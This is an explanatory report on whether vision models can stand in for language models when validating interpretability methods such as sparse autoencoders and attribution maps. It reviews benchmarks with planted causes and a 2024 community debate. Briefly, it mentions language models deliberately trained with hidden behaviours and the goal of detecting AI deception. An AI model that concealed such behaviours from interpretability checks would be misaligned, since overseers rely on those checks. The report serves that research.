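# Are vision models good model organisms for validating interpretability methods?

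## What it takes to check an interpretability method

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers don't specify what a network learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field), which is why the field exists. They choose a design and a training procedure, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. An interpretability method produces a claim about a trained network, for instance that a certain part of a photograph decided the label, or that a certain neuron responds to wheels.

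An interpretability method's claims about how a network reached its answer are hard to check, because anyone who already knew that would not need the method. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, concludes that explanations of real models generally have no ground truth to be checked against, and that people cannot supply it.

Images partly solve this problem. Anyone can point to the dog in a photograph, and an experimenter can paint a shape into a picture and make the label depend on it. This gives researchers some *ground truth*, a right answer they know independently of the method being tested. Researchers know much less in advance about language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, which are the ones that most need explaining. Whether a method's record on images predicts its reliability on text depends first on exactly what the experimenter knows in the image case.

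### Networks for images and networks for text

A vision network takes in a grid of pixel values and most commonly returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The older design, the convolutional network, slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a map, called a channel, of how strongly its pattern is present at each location, and the next layer slides its own filters across those maps. A *unit* is a single neuron or, in a convolutional network, a single channel, and its activation is its output for a given input. Barez and colleagues recount that Zeiler and Fergus inspected the convolutional network AlexNet in 2014 and found edge detectors in the early layers and responses to more complex patterns in later ones.

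A language model takes text that has been split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers. A *vision transformer* applies the same design to images by cutting them into square patches and treating each patch as a token. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) study one in *Concept Regions Matter*, inside CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. This transformer divides a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid and turns each of the 196 patches into a vector, a list of numbers. An extra vector, the *class token*, collects information from the patches during processing, and its final value represents the whole image.

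In both kinds of transformer every token has a running vector, and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some normalisation steps, the update at layer $\ell$ is

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention step, Attn, moves information between positions, so a word can draw on an earlier word, or a patch on a distant patch. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step then transforms each position separately. The running vectors $h$ make up the *residual stream*. Because layers only add to it, researchers can write its contents at any depth as the starting vectors plus the contributions of all earlier steps, and then examine what a single step added.

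### Units, features and sparse autoencoders

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve at a given angle or a mention of a city. Interpretation would be easy if each unit represented one feature. Some units come close, such as the curve detectors in the image classifier InceptionV1. But many others are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a label that fits some of those things is wrong about the rest.

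*Superposition* is the best-known explanation for polysemantic units. Suppose a network must represent many more features than the $d$ dimensions of its activations. It has too few units to give each feature its own, but it can represent each feature as a direction if the directions overlap slightly. A $d$-dimensional space can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions but many more nearly perpendicular ones, and the overlaps do little harm as long as few features are present at once. Each unit then helps represent many features. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic units can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for all their features, so finding such units does not establish superposition.

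Whether features tend to align with single units also depends on where in the network one looks. Alignment is more likely in the hidden layer of an MLP, where a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, acts on each unit separately. No such function acts on the residual stream, so a feature there may lie along any direction.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small second network that tries to recover those directions. Researchers collect activation vectors $x$ from the network under study and train the SAE to rebuild each one from a few entries of a large dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the sparse code $z$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as

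$$z = f(W^{\mathrm{enc}}x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_j z_j\, d_j ,$$

where $f$ leaves most entries of $z$ at zero and $d_j$, a column of the decoder matrix $W^{\mathrm{dec}}$, is the direction belonging to entry $j$. Each entry of the dictionary is a *latent*, and the hope is that it corresponds to one feature. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1\right].$$

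The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $z$, penalizes dense codes, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. The *L0* is the average number of latents active at once. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents with an L0 between 80 and 320, so an activation used less than half a per cent of the dictionary on average.

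Sparsity depends on the number of nonzero entries in $z$, but the penalty uses their sum because the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it directly. Training could lower the sum without making the code any sparser, by shrinking the entries of $z$ and lengthening the directions $d_j$ to compensate. Designers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every $d_j$ at one. Some newer versions, such as the TopK SAE, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries.

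*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same equations to image models, changing only the source of $x$. The loss has no term for meaning in either case. A person or a language model makes the separate claim that a latent stands for "striped belly" after looking at the inputs that activate it most.

### Attribution maps and feature visualisation

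Two older kinds of method produce pictures. An *attribution map*, or saliency map, scores how much each pixel, patch or word contributed to an output. Some techniques compute the scores from gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if a pixel changed slightly. Others hide part of the input and measure how the output changes. Agarwal and colleagues take the second approach. Their method groups similar patches into clusters, cuts the class token off from one cluster $k$ at a time, and records the drop $s - s_k$ in the similarity between image and caption. Regions that cause a larger drop appear hotter on the map.

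*Feature visualisation* generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or latent. An optimiser starts from noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the activation, usually while also favouring natural-looking images. The result is an extreme case and need not resemble anything in the photographs that activate the unit in ordinary use.

Both techniques are known for attractive output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that the structure the techniques display may be only weakly related to the computation they are meant to explain.

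### Model organisms in biology and in AI safety

Biologists have long studied one system to learn about another. In a widely accepted definition quoted by the hosts of the Big Biology podcast episode *Life in the lab*, Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli (2011) defined model organisms as non-human species that scientists study extensively in the hope that the results will hold for other organisms, particularly more complex ones. The US National Institutes of Health drew up an official list of model organisms in 2000 that included the mouse, the fruit fly, the zebrafish and budding yeast, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026).

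Ankeny and Leonelli ask which other species a model organism can represent (its scope) and which of their properties it represents (its target). For a vision model, the scope would be language models. The target is slightly unusual, because the property is how well an interpretability method works on the network. Biologists also use the word "surrogate" for an animal that substitutes for one particular target species, and a surrogate has to respond to manipulation as that species would. By that standard, a method that fails on vision models should also fail on language models. Biologists extrapolating from mice to humans can rely on common descent, but extrapolation between networks can rely only on common designs and training methods.

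Around 2023, AI safety researchers began using "model organism" in a narrower sense, for a network in which they deliberately cause a failure to study it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for language models that researchers train to show an undesired or unnatural behaviour and then use as testbeds. One of its models mentions submarines whenever the context is military. From here on, this report uses "model organism" in the biologist's sense and calls a network with a deliberately trained hidden behaviour a *planted-behaviour model*.

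### Four kinds of ground truth

"We know the right answer" can mean several things, and experiments that sound alike may rest on quite different knowledge.

The most plentiful ground truth is about the *input*. People have outlined the animals in huge numbers of photographs and labeled which birds have striped bellies. But these labels don't show what a network does with the picture. A latent that fires on most pictures of striped birds may be responding to a background common in those pictures, so Klotz and colleagues add pairs of images that differ in a single attribute.

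Researchers can establish ground truth about the *task* by building data in which only one thing determines the label. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) rejects bird outlines as ground truth for attribution maps, because a network may classify birds partly by their surroundings. It instead uses synthetic pictures of circles, squares and triangles, filled or empty, placed over crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. Colour, angle, size and position are random, so the background carries no information about the label, and a network that classifies well must be using the shape. This is still an inference about the network, and it doesn't establish which part of the shape the network uses. If the network recognised a triangle by one corner, a map that highlighted only that corner could be correct and still score badly against the full outline. *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations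 Regarding Ground Truth* (2023) cites experiments in which deep networks did not necessarily use the important features that the designers had put into synthetic data.

Ground truth about the *mechanism* requires writing the weights by hand or using a compiler to translate a short program into weights. Every internal step is then known, but the network isn't a product of training. Korznikov and colleagues take a related approach to testing SAEs, using artificial activations instead of a network. They draw 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and add up about 20 of them at a time to make each activation. They then train four SAE designs on these activations, setting each to the correct dictionary size and L0. With some features common and many rare, as seems to happen in practice, all four designs explained 71% of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9% of the true directions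 and the best, TopK, found 43%. On real activations, the true directions are unknown, so researchers would have seen only the respectable 71%. The experiment assumes the superposition hypothesis, that activations are sums of sparse directions. SAEs were designed for this kind of data, which makes the poor recovery more worrying, if anything.

A planted-behaviour model provides ground truth about *behaviour*. The experimenter knows the model has the submarine habit because she trained it in, but she does not know how the weights produce it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) observes that two models may behave identically while relying on radically different internal mechanisms. Identifying the habit therefore shows that a method can detect it, but does not check any explanation the method gives of the mechanism.

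### A cow on grass

A network that correctly labels a photograph of a cow in a meadow "cow" may be detecting the grass rather than the animal. Most cows in training photographs stand on grass, so detecting grass is a workable way to get cows right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives this as a standard case of a shortcut, along with the reverse case, in which a network may label a lush hillside without any animals a "herd of grazing sheep".

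Beery, Van Horn and Perona ran cow pictures through a commercial tagging service in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018). It tagged a cow on an alpine pasture as "cow" with 0.99 confidence, but its top five tags for a cow on a beach included water, beach and seashore, and not cow. They then measured the effect of location using automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest. A classifier trained at some camera sites got 19% of images wrong at those sites and 41% wrong at new ones, though the species and region were the same. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and just under 20%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double. Newer models that answer questions about pictures, including Qwen3.5-9B, also infer absent objects from familiar backgrounds, which *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*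 (2026) treats as an important source of false answers.

Suppose an attribution method, given the meadow picture, returns a map with all the heat on the cow. The map looks right and matches a human annotator's outline, but it is wrong if the network relied on the grass. If the heat is on the grass instead, either the method has failed or it has correctly exposed a flaw in the network, and, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes, nobody can tell which by looking. If the network did rely on the grass, a benchmark that scores maps by their overlap with the cow would rate the wrong map above the correct one.

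In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation *plausible* if it convinces people and *faithful* if it matches the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can be either without the other. They imagine a judge who relies on a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the program's reasoning. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. The distinction also applies to the latest methods for language models, some of which describe activations in ordinary sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description in which the model decides to soften bad news. The description reads very well but could still be false.

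Researchers have to change a picture to find out which parts of it a network uses. *Noise or Signal* (2020) reports that networks trained on backgrounds alone, with the objects removed, reached 40 to 50% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 11%. This shows that a network can learn from backgrounds, but not how much ordinary classifiers rely on them. To measure that reliance, the paper pastes objects onto new backgrounds, some from pictures of the same class and some from a random class, and takes the gap in accuracy between the two. Hu and colleagues make the more general point that information researchers can read out of a network may play no part in producing its behaviour.

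Agarwal and colleagues did the swap on a larger scale. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place every object in 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy fell by about 24 percentage points on average, but the drop was small for some classes and more than 50 points for others. Some of the loss may be due to the editing, and the researchers also distrust accuracy as a guide to what a network uses. In one of their examples, CLIP correctly identifies a water ouzel, a bird of mountain streams, because of the water around it, so a correct answer can hide reliance on the background. On an earlier benchmark that sorts animal photographs into easy and hard backgrounds, CLIP misclassified 32% of the easy set and 47% of the hard set, but they traced only about 6% and 7%, respectively, to the background. Most of the other mistakes were confusions between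 similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. However, this breakdown of the mistakes comes from their own attribution maps, so it depends on those maps being accurate.

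## The arguments for and against testing on images first

Much of the early work in *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, was on image classifiers. Most of the field has since moved to language models. Neel Nanda, who specialises in language models, discussed that shift in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems. The image results had helped convince him that reverse-engineering a network was possible. But he expected language models to play a larger part in the most consequential future systems, and guessed that, all else being equal, additional effort should go to them. He also thought that at least some insights transfer between image and language models, and he wanted the field to keep its research diverse.

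### The 2024 debate

Joseph (2024) made a stronger case for vision in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*. The post, written in collaboration with Nanda, introduced Prisma, a software library for applying language-model interpretability tools to vision transformers. It mainly argued that interpretability research on modalities (kinds of data) other than text is crucial for safety, because advanced AI will handle images as well as text. This is a reason to study vision models for their own sake, but it doesn't bear on whether they are a good place to test methods meant for language models.

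One commenter found the word "crucial" odd, saying that mechanistic interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. They compared the argument to saying that fusion researchers can't study only how to build fusion plants in the United States, because many countries will eventually need them. In their view, the main obstacle is getting fusion to work anywhere. The commenter accepted that researchers should check other modalities for extra obstacles, and called the work a reasonable way to diversify. Joseph mostly agreed.

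The analogy is a stronger argument against extending a technique that doesn't work yet to vision models than against using vision models to get it working, which would be more like building a cheap experimental reactor. A second commenter argued roughly this, suggesting that some insights may hold across modalities but be easier to discover in image models.

Image generators are far smaller than language models that do comparably impressive things, which was part of the argument for testing on images first. Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from captions, was tiny compared with the language models of 2024, and its autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds pictures, was smaller still. Researchers who begin with toy networks therefore have less scaling up to do before they reach a network worth understanding.

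For some image models, researchers also know what the ideal output would be. An autoencoder should return the picture it received. Other networks store a single three-dimensional scene in their weights. A researcher can build a scene of any complexity in 3D-modelling software, train a network on pictures of it, and then look up the right answer for any point in the scene. But nobody knows the ideal scores for a language model to give each possible next word, so a researcher who finds that a component makes a certain word more likely can only judge whether that seems sensible.

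This knowledge would allow much finer measurements, but it is about a model's output and doesn't explain how the model produces it. Researchers also lack it for many of the vision models they use to check methods. The commenter was thinking of generators and autoencoders, and said that a classifier's ideal scores are as unknown as a language model's. InceptionV1 is a classifier, and CLIP's similarity scores have no known ideal values either.

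### Concepts without names

The same commenter suspected that language models seem easier to understand than they are. Researchers tend to pick a concept they already have a word for and search the network for it. For example, they have looked for the mechanism that identifies indirect objects, which lets a model work out who received the drink in "John gave a drink to Mary". They also tend to call an SAE latent interpretable when it matches a familiar idea. But a language model may owe some of its ability to useful categories people have never named. Researchers who come across one are likely to blame their method or call the model's behaviour bizarre.

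People have fewer ready-made categories for images than for language. Photographers, lighting experts and vision scientists have names for some visual structure, but the commenter expected those names to cover relatively little of what an image generator represents. Researchers working on such a model would have to deal with concepts that have no names, and they could then apply what they learned to language models.

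Joseph went further and suggested that language may be the special case, because words are a layer on top of perception and culture has already divided the world into pieces that suit people. A method that works on text may therefore depend on these divisions, which other data lack. Joseph compared language interpretability to algebra and multimodal interpretability to abstract algebra. The categories in DINO, a family of vision models trained on unlabelled images, might be less like human ones than CLIP's, which were learned from captions. Joseph described these ideas as intuitions that still needed formalising.

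*Bridging the VLM and mech interp communities for multimodal interpretability*, a later post by Joseph, gives a possible example of an insight that would matter for both kinds of network. Joseph doubts that superposition is a good way to think about neurons that respond to several things. Some neurons may instead represent different things at different activation strengths. An earlier study of CLIP found a politics neuron that represented Donald Trump or LGBTQ themes depending on how strongly it activated. Researchers who look only at the images that activate a neuron most strongly would miss this, and the same could happen with text.

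Nameless concepts may be a good reason to develop methods on images, but they don't help with checking methods, because the checks depend on names. An experimenter can score a method on "triangle" or "striped belly" because people agree on what those are. In one trial that Joseph describes, GPT-4o received photographs overlaid with heatmaps of where a neuron was active and had to identify what the neuron detected. The correct answer was tree branches in the background, but GPT-4o answered with the faces and bodies of birds, a rabbit's face and a dog's body. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Joseph expected such descriptions to improve with the models that write them. Anyone could see the mistake, because "branches" is an ordinary word and the branches were visible in the highlighted areas. If the neuron had responded to some nameless quality of the light, nobody would have had a correct answer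 to compare with.

Participants also disagreed about what would count as success. One replied to the sceptic that interpretability aims to demystify models, and said it had already explained in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt. The sceptic doubted this, and another commenter was still confused about in-context learning. The sceptic wanted methods to do specific jobs better than existing alternatives, at least in test beds. Images with a planted cause can serve as such test beds, but to meet the sceptic's standard, a method would have to find the planted cause better than simpler methods do.

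### What a pass or a failure is worth

Testing on images can validate an interpretability method for language models only if the method recovers the truth on images and that result carries over to language models. A simple calculation shows how much a researcher can learn from the test when neither condition is certain.

Call a method *sound* if it gives correct answers on language models, and suppose a researcher begins with a probability of 0.5 that it is. Suppose also that a sound method passes the image test with probability 0.9 and an unsound one with probability 0.4. Bayes' rule then gives

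$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.4}\approx0.69,$$

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times0.6}\approx0.14.$$

A pass raises the researcher's probability modestly, from 0.5 to 0.69, while a failure lowers it to 0.14. A pass multiplies the odds by $0.9/0.4=2.25$, and a failure divides them by $0.6/0.1=6$.

The numbers are invented, but the condition behind the asymmetry is general. Let $a$ be the probability that a sound method passes and $b$ the probability that an unsound one does, with $a$ larger than $b$. A failure moves the odds further than a pass when

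$$\frac{1-b}{1-a}>\frac{a}{b},\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad a+b>1.$$

A failure is therefore stronger evidence than a pass when the test is lenient, meaning that nearly all sound methods pass and a fair share of unsound ones do too. Researchers should expect a lenient test if images are easier than language. A method that works on language should then also work on images, so $a$ is high, and some methods will work on images but not on language, so $b$ is well above zero. If images are harder, a pass can be the stronger evidence. The table shows four possibilities, each starting from a belief of 0.5.

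| Assumption | Sound method passes | Unsound method passes | Belief after a pass | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images are easier | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Images are easier, but the test is stricter | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Images are harder | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Images are barely related to language | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The two arguments for working on images therefore support opposite readings of the same result. If image models are attractive because they are small and their answers are known, a method's failure on them should worry people who use it on text, and a success should reassure them only a little. If Joseph is right that perception is the more general and less tidy case, a success is strong evidence for the method and a failure is weaker evidence against it.

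It is easier to tell what an image contains than what a text does, but it can be harder to change one thing in an image without changing the rest. Replacing "Mary" with "Anna" in a sentence leaves the other words as they were, while removing a cow from a picture of a meadow requires inventing the grass behind it. Nanda expected that extending causal scrubbing, a test of claimed mechanisms, to images would take significant conceptual work because precisely controlled inputs are much harder to create there. Rudman, in *Foundations in Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability*, attributes the small amount of mechanistic work on models that combine images and text to a lack of good ways to corrupt images. A method that relies on controlled changes could therefore fail on images because of poor inputs and still be sound on text.

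Incorrect ground truth also lowers $a$. For example, a benchmark might reward a heatmap for highlighting the cow when the network relied on the grass. Researchers can do more about $b$, by adding controls that unsound methods are likely to fail. In the second row of the table, a stricter test of this kind makes a pass much stronger evidence.

Repeating the image test helps less than it might seem, because every image test relies on the same second step, from images to language. A method that works on images but fails on text will keep passing however many image tests researchers run. Three passes at the original numbers would raise the belief from 0.5 to about 0.92 only if the tests were independent evidence about language.

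### Differences that could stop a result carrying over

Joseph describes vision interpretability as language interpretability seen "in a fun-house mirror". Many techniques carry over because vision transformers are similar in design to language models, but several differences could change what the techniques find. How much each difference matters depends on what the technique relies on.

Images are continuous, but text is discrete. Feature visualisation relies on changing pixels by tiny amounts, and words can't be changed that way, so the technique can't run on text in the same form. This difference matters less for an SAE because it works on activation vectors, which are continuous in both vision and language models.

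Language models also have a fixed vocabulary, often around 50,000 tokens, which researchers can use to translate internal vectors into words. Vision models have no standard equivalent. Joseph notes that a yellow patch on a goldfinch could represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal". Without a standard vocabulary, researchers often use the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When Joseph used a classifier's final step to label single patches, it labeled the middle of a green apple "bagel". An error like that could come from the network, the method or the short list of labels.

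Attention in a standard vision transformer lets every patch draw on every other patch, whereas a token in most language models can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This one-way order helps researchers trace how information moves through a text, and without it the direction of flow can be unclear. *Induction heads*, attention components that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, would have to look different in a vision transformer, if they exist there at all. Joseph proposes restricting a vision transformer to one-way attention, which would separate the effect of attention direction from the effects of other differences between vision and language models.

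Vision models also have different training goals from language models, which learn to predict the next token. An image classifier learns to choose one label for the whole picture, and CLIP learns by *contrastive* training, which teaches it to represent matching images and captions similarly and mismatched ones differently. Joseph considers it an open question whether different goals produce different internal structures. Some image generators predict one token after another, much as language models do, and would be a closer match, though Joseph noted in 2024 that they were not often used. InceptionV1 resembles language models less than any vision transformer does, because it has neither attention nor a residual stream.

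Contrastive training can also make a method look better than it would on an ordinary language model. Because CLIP places images and text in a shared space, researchers can label the parts of its image network by finding the captions whose vectors match them best. Joseph notes that this technique is not prominent in work on language models and, in its basic form, doesn't suit vision models trained without text. Its success on CLIP may depend on the shared space, so it is weak evidence that the same approach would work on other models.

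Measurements have already shown that SAEs can have much less sparse codes on vision models than on language models, and a check on attribution methods has given different results for images and text.

The largest gap is in behaviour. An image classifier only outputs a set of scores. It doesn't plan later words or deceive anyone, so researchers can't use it to test whether a method detects planning or deception. Even if a method located every painted triangle, researchers would know little more about whether it would expose a lie. The image result would be more relevant if deception, like other features, were stored as a direction that an SAE can recover, but researchers can test that assumption only on models capable of deception.

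## Experiments in which the cause of the decision was planted

Experimenters can make an image test stricter by planting the cause of the decision. They build images in which only one region can predict the label, for example by pasting a shape at a random place on a random background and labelling the picture by the shape. They train a network on these images and check that it classifies new ones well. Then they run an attribution method on the network and measure how much of each attribution map's weight falls on the predictive region.

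### Scoring a map against chance

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, call this share the mass accuracy. If $R_p$ is the weight that the map gives to pixel $p$, and $G$ is the set of pixels in the planted region, then

$$\text{mass accuracy}=\frac{\sum_{p\in G}R_p}{\sum_{p}R_p}.$$

A perfect map scores 1, but the score for a useless map depends on the size of the region, so raw scores from benchmarks with regions of different sizes are not comparable. If the shape covers 2% of the image, or about 1,000 pixels at 224 by 224, a uniform map puts 2% of its weight there, and so does random noise on average. A map that puts 40% of its weight on the shape is then at twenty times chance, although most of its weight is outside the shape. If the shape covered 40% of the image, a map with 69% of its weight inside it would be at only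 1.7 times chance.

Mass accuracy doesn't penalise a map that highlights only one corner of the shape, whereas a comparison with the full outline would. Arras and colleagues add a second score, which counts how many of the map's n hottest pixels lie inside the region, where n is the number of pixels in the region. They also tried ten ways of combining the three colour channels into a single map and reported the best one for each interpretability method. Someone working without ground truth couldn't tell which one was best.

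### Pasted objects, rendered scenes and artificial birds

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of ten kinds of object appeared in each of ten kinds of scene 1,000 times. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, so a dog should matter a lot to the object network and hardly at all to the scene network. To confirm this, they removed the objects. The object network's accuracy fell from 91% to about 10%, the rate expected from guessing, while the scene network's rose from 94% to 95.5%. When they replaced the scenes with grey, the scene network's accuracy fell to the guessing rate instead.

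A sound attribution method should therefore give the dog much more weight in the object network than in the scene network. Of the heatmap methods, Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map by combining the channels of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients, showed this contrast most clearly. TCAV did slightly better, but it scores a whole concept such as "dog" and produces no map. Guided Backpropagation, which passes only positive signals back through the network, did badly. Its maps hardly changed across a series of networks that relied less and less on the dog, and the dog's edges were always visible.

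In another test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network gave almost the same output with or without it, though it still looked like a dog. In over 80% of the pictures, most methods gave the area much more weight when the dog was there. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. But the plain gradient had shown little contrast between the object and scene networks, so the ranking of methods depended on the test even within one benchmark.

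In many photographs the object is large and central, so a map can do well on the test by highlighting the middle. Arras and colleagues used a network that answers questions about computer-rendered scenes of three to ten simple solids. "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" makes one object relevant, and a different question about the same picture makes another one relevant, so a method can't do well by highlighting every object. About 40,000 of their 140,000 questions have a single target. For the rest, which include counting and comparing, they found no unique definition of the relevant objects and used several alternative masks. They compared ten methods, and some of their conclusions contradicted earlier studies.

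The benchmark left the images unaltered, so the network never saw anything unlike its training data. But its scoring depended on an assumption about which objects the network used. A network might classify a sphere as tiny by comparing it with its neighbours, and the benchmark would then count any weight an explanation gave the neighbours as an error.

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) measured which bird parts the network used. They designed cartoon birds with interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails and wings, and defined 50 species by different combinations of these parts. Because the birds are drawn by computer, the researchers could remove a part and show what was behind it. The training images included birds with missing parts, so such birds were not new to the network. The researchers used the drop in the species score when a part was removed as the measure of that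 part's true importance.

The study covered 24 combinations of method and network. BagNet, a network that examines small patches separately and adds up the evidence, did best overall, possibly because heatmaps suit networks that work this way. Among methods that run on any network, Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, did best on average. ProtoPNet, a network that explains its answers by matching patches of the picture to patches from training images, did poorly. In a check of 1,000 patches, only 510 touched the same part of the bird as the patch they were supposed to resemble.

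The methods ranked differently on different networks. Grad-CAM seemed to work better on convolutional networks than on a vision transformer, while a method designed for transformers had the second-best score overall. This matters for language models because most of them are transformers. Every method was weak at estimating the relative importance of the parts, even when it found the right areas.

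### Making sure the network uses the cue

The main objection to these experiments is that a network may not use the planted cue. In one earlier dataset, the background perfectly predicted whether the animal was a dog or a bird, and the designers assumed that a correct attribution map would highlight the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on this dataset and found that it could classify accurately from either the background or the animal alone, so a map that highlighted the animal could also have been correct.

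They also had doubts about Yang and Kim's check. A network may fail on an object surrounded by grey because it has never seen such a picture, so the failure would be weak evidence of what it uses in ordinary pictures. Cutting an object out can also leave its outline behind, and the network could use the outline to identify the object.

Their solution was to make every other cue useless. They collected photographs of easily confused bird species and reassigned the labels, keeping each original label with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. A network that uses only the bird then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$, which is 50% when $r=0.5$. Next they altered the pictures that had one of the two new labels, for instance by adding a watermark, blurring the edges or shifting the colours in a stripe. A network that scores well above 50% on a reasonably large test set must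 be using the alteration. They counted the whole area where an alteration could appear as the correct region, even in unaltered pictures, because the absence of an alteration is also a cue.

Seventy of the 100 networks trained this way passed 95% accuracy. Nearly all the weight should then have been inside the region, but none of the five methods tested put it there consistently. SHAP, which divides credit among pixels using a rule from game theory, did best. It put 69% of its weight on regions that covered 40% of the picture on average, which is the 1.7 times chance in the example above. Methods often did better when the presence of a watermark was the reason for the answer than when its absence was. Accuracy rose during training, so the networks must have been relying more on the cue, but only SHAP's maps of watermarks showed this clearly.

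Zhou and colleagues then raised $r$, so that the bird carried some information again. The rule behind SHAP, the Shapley value, implies a minimum share for the planted cue. Accuracy is 0.5 with no information, at most $r$ with only the bird, and about 1 with the cue. The cue's credit is the average of what it adds to nothing and what it adds to the bird, and the bird's credit follows in the same way:

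$$v_{\text{cue}}\ge\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-r)\big],\qquad v_{\text{bird}}\le\tfrac12\big[(r-0.5)+(1-1)\big].$$

The two always add up to $\tfrac12$, so the cue's share is at least $1.5-r$, or 70% when $r=0.8$. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations, even though it is supposed to approximate the Shapley value.

The same design works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. A small network learned the rule with over 97% accuracy. Some researchers read attention weights as a measure of each word's importance. In this network, the articles received 8.6% of the total attention weight. They made up 7.9% of the words, so this was barely better than chance.

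Random labels guarantee that the network uses the cue, but they also limit the experiment to artefacts unrelated to the subject of the picture. Removing parts, as Hesse and colleagues did, works with more natural cues but can make important parts appear unimportant. If either the beak or the tail is enough to identify a bird, removing only one of them doesn't change the answer. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats each part separately, so they also tested whether the highlighted parts were enough on their own to produce the same answer.

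An experimenter can avoid both problems by writing the weights by hand. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) does this for small networks that take a row of numbers as input. Each network performs one simple calculation, such as a weighted sum or a logical "and". Nearly every method gave exact results for the weighted sum. In another network, one feature cancels the effect of a second. This reduces the gradient to zero, so gradient methods gave both features a score of zero.

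Those methods did better when Lee and colleagues trained a network to do the same calculation. Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-written network and 0.060 on the trained one. The researchers suspect the trained network spreads the cancellation over many units, so some gradient survives. If so, we can be certain of the answer only for a kind of network that training doesn't produce.

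Hand-written networks are still very good at exposing faulty software. DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, had an error of 62.9 on a network where it should have had none. Lee and colleagues traced the error to Captum, a software library widely used by researchers, which was applying a normalisation step in the wrong place. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. On a trained version of the network, the faulty code had an error of only 0.002, so the mistake would have been easy to miss.

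### Whether the rankings agree

Recent results make it harder, if anything, to name a best method. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) turned the cartoon birds into black-and-white silhouettes and measured the importance of each part by removing it. It scored six methods in several ways, including the overlap between a method's map and the true importance, where 1 is perfect. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients had the highest overlap, at 0.38. LIME, which hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the results, had the lowest, at 0.29.

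Another score measured how well a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance. LIME was now far ahead with 0.93, while Integrated Gradients got 0.51. LIME probably did well because it first divides the picture into regions, which separates the bird from the empty background almost automatically. It was much worse at identifying which parts of the bird mattered.

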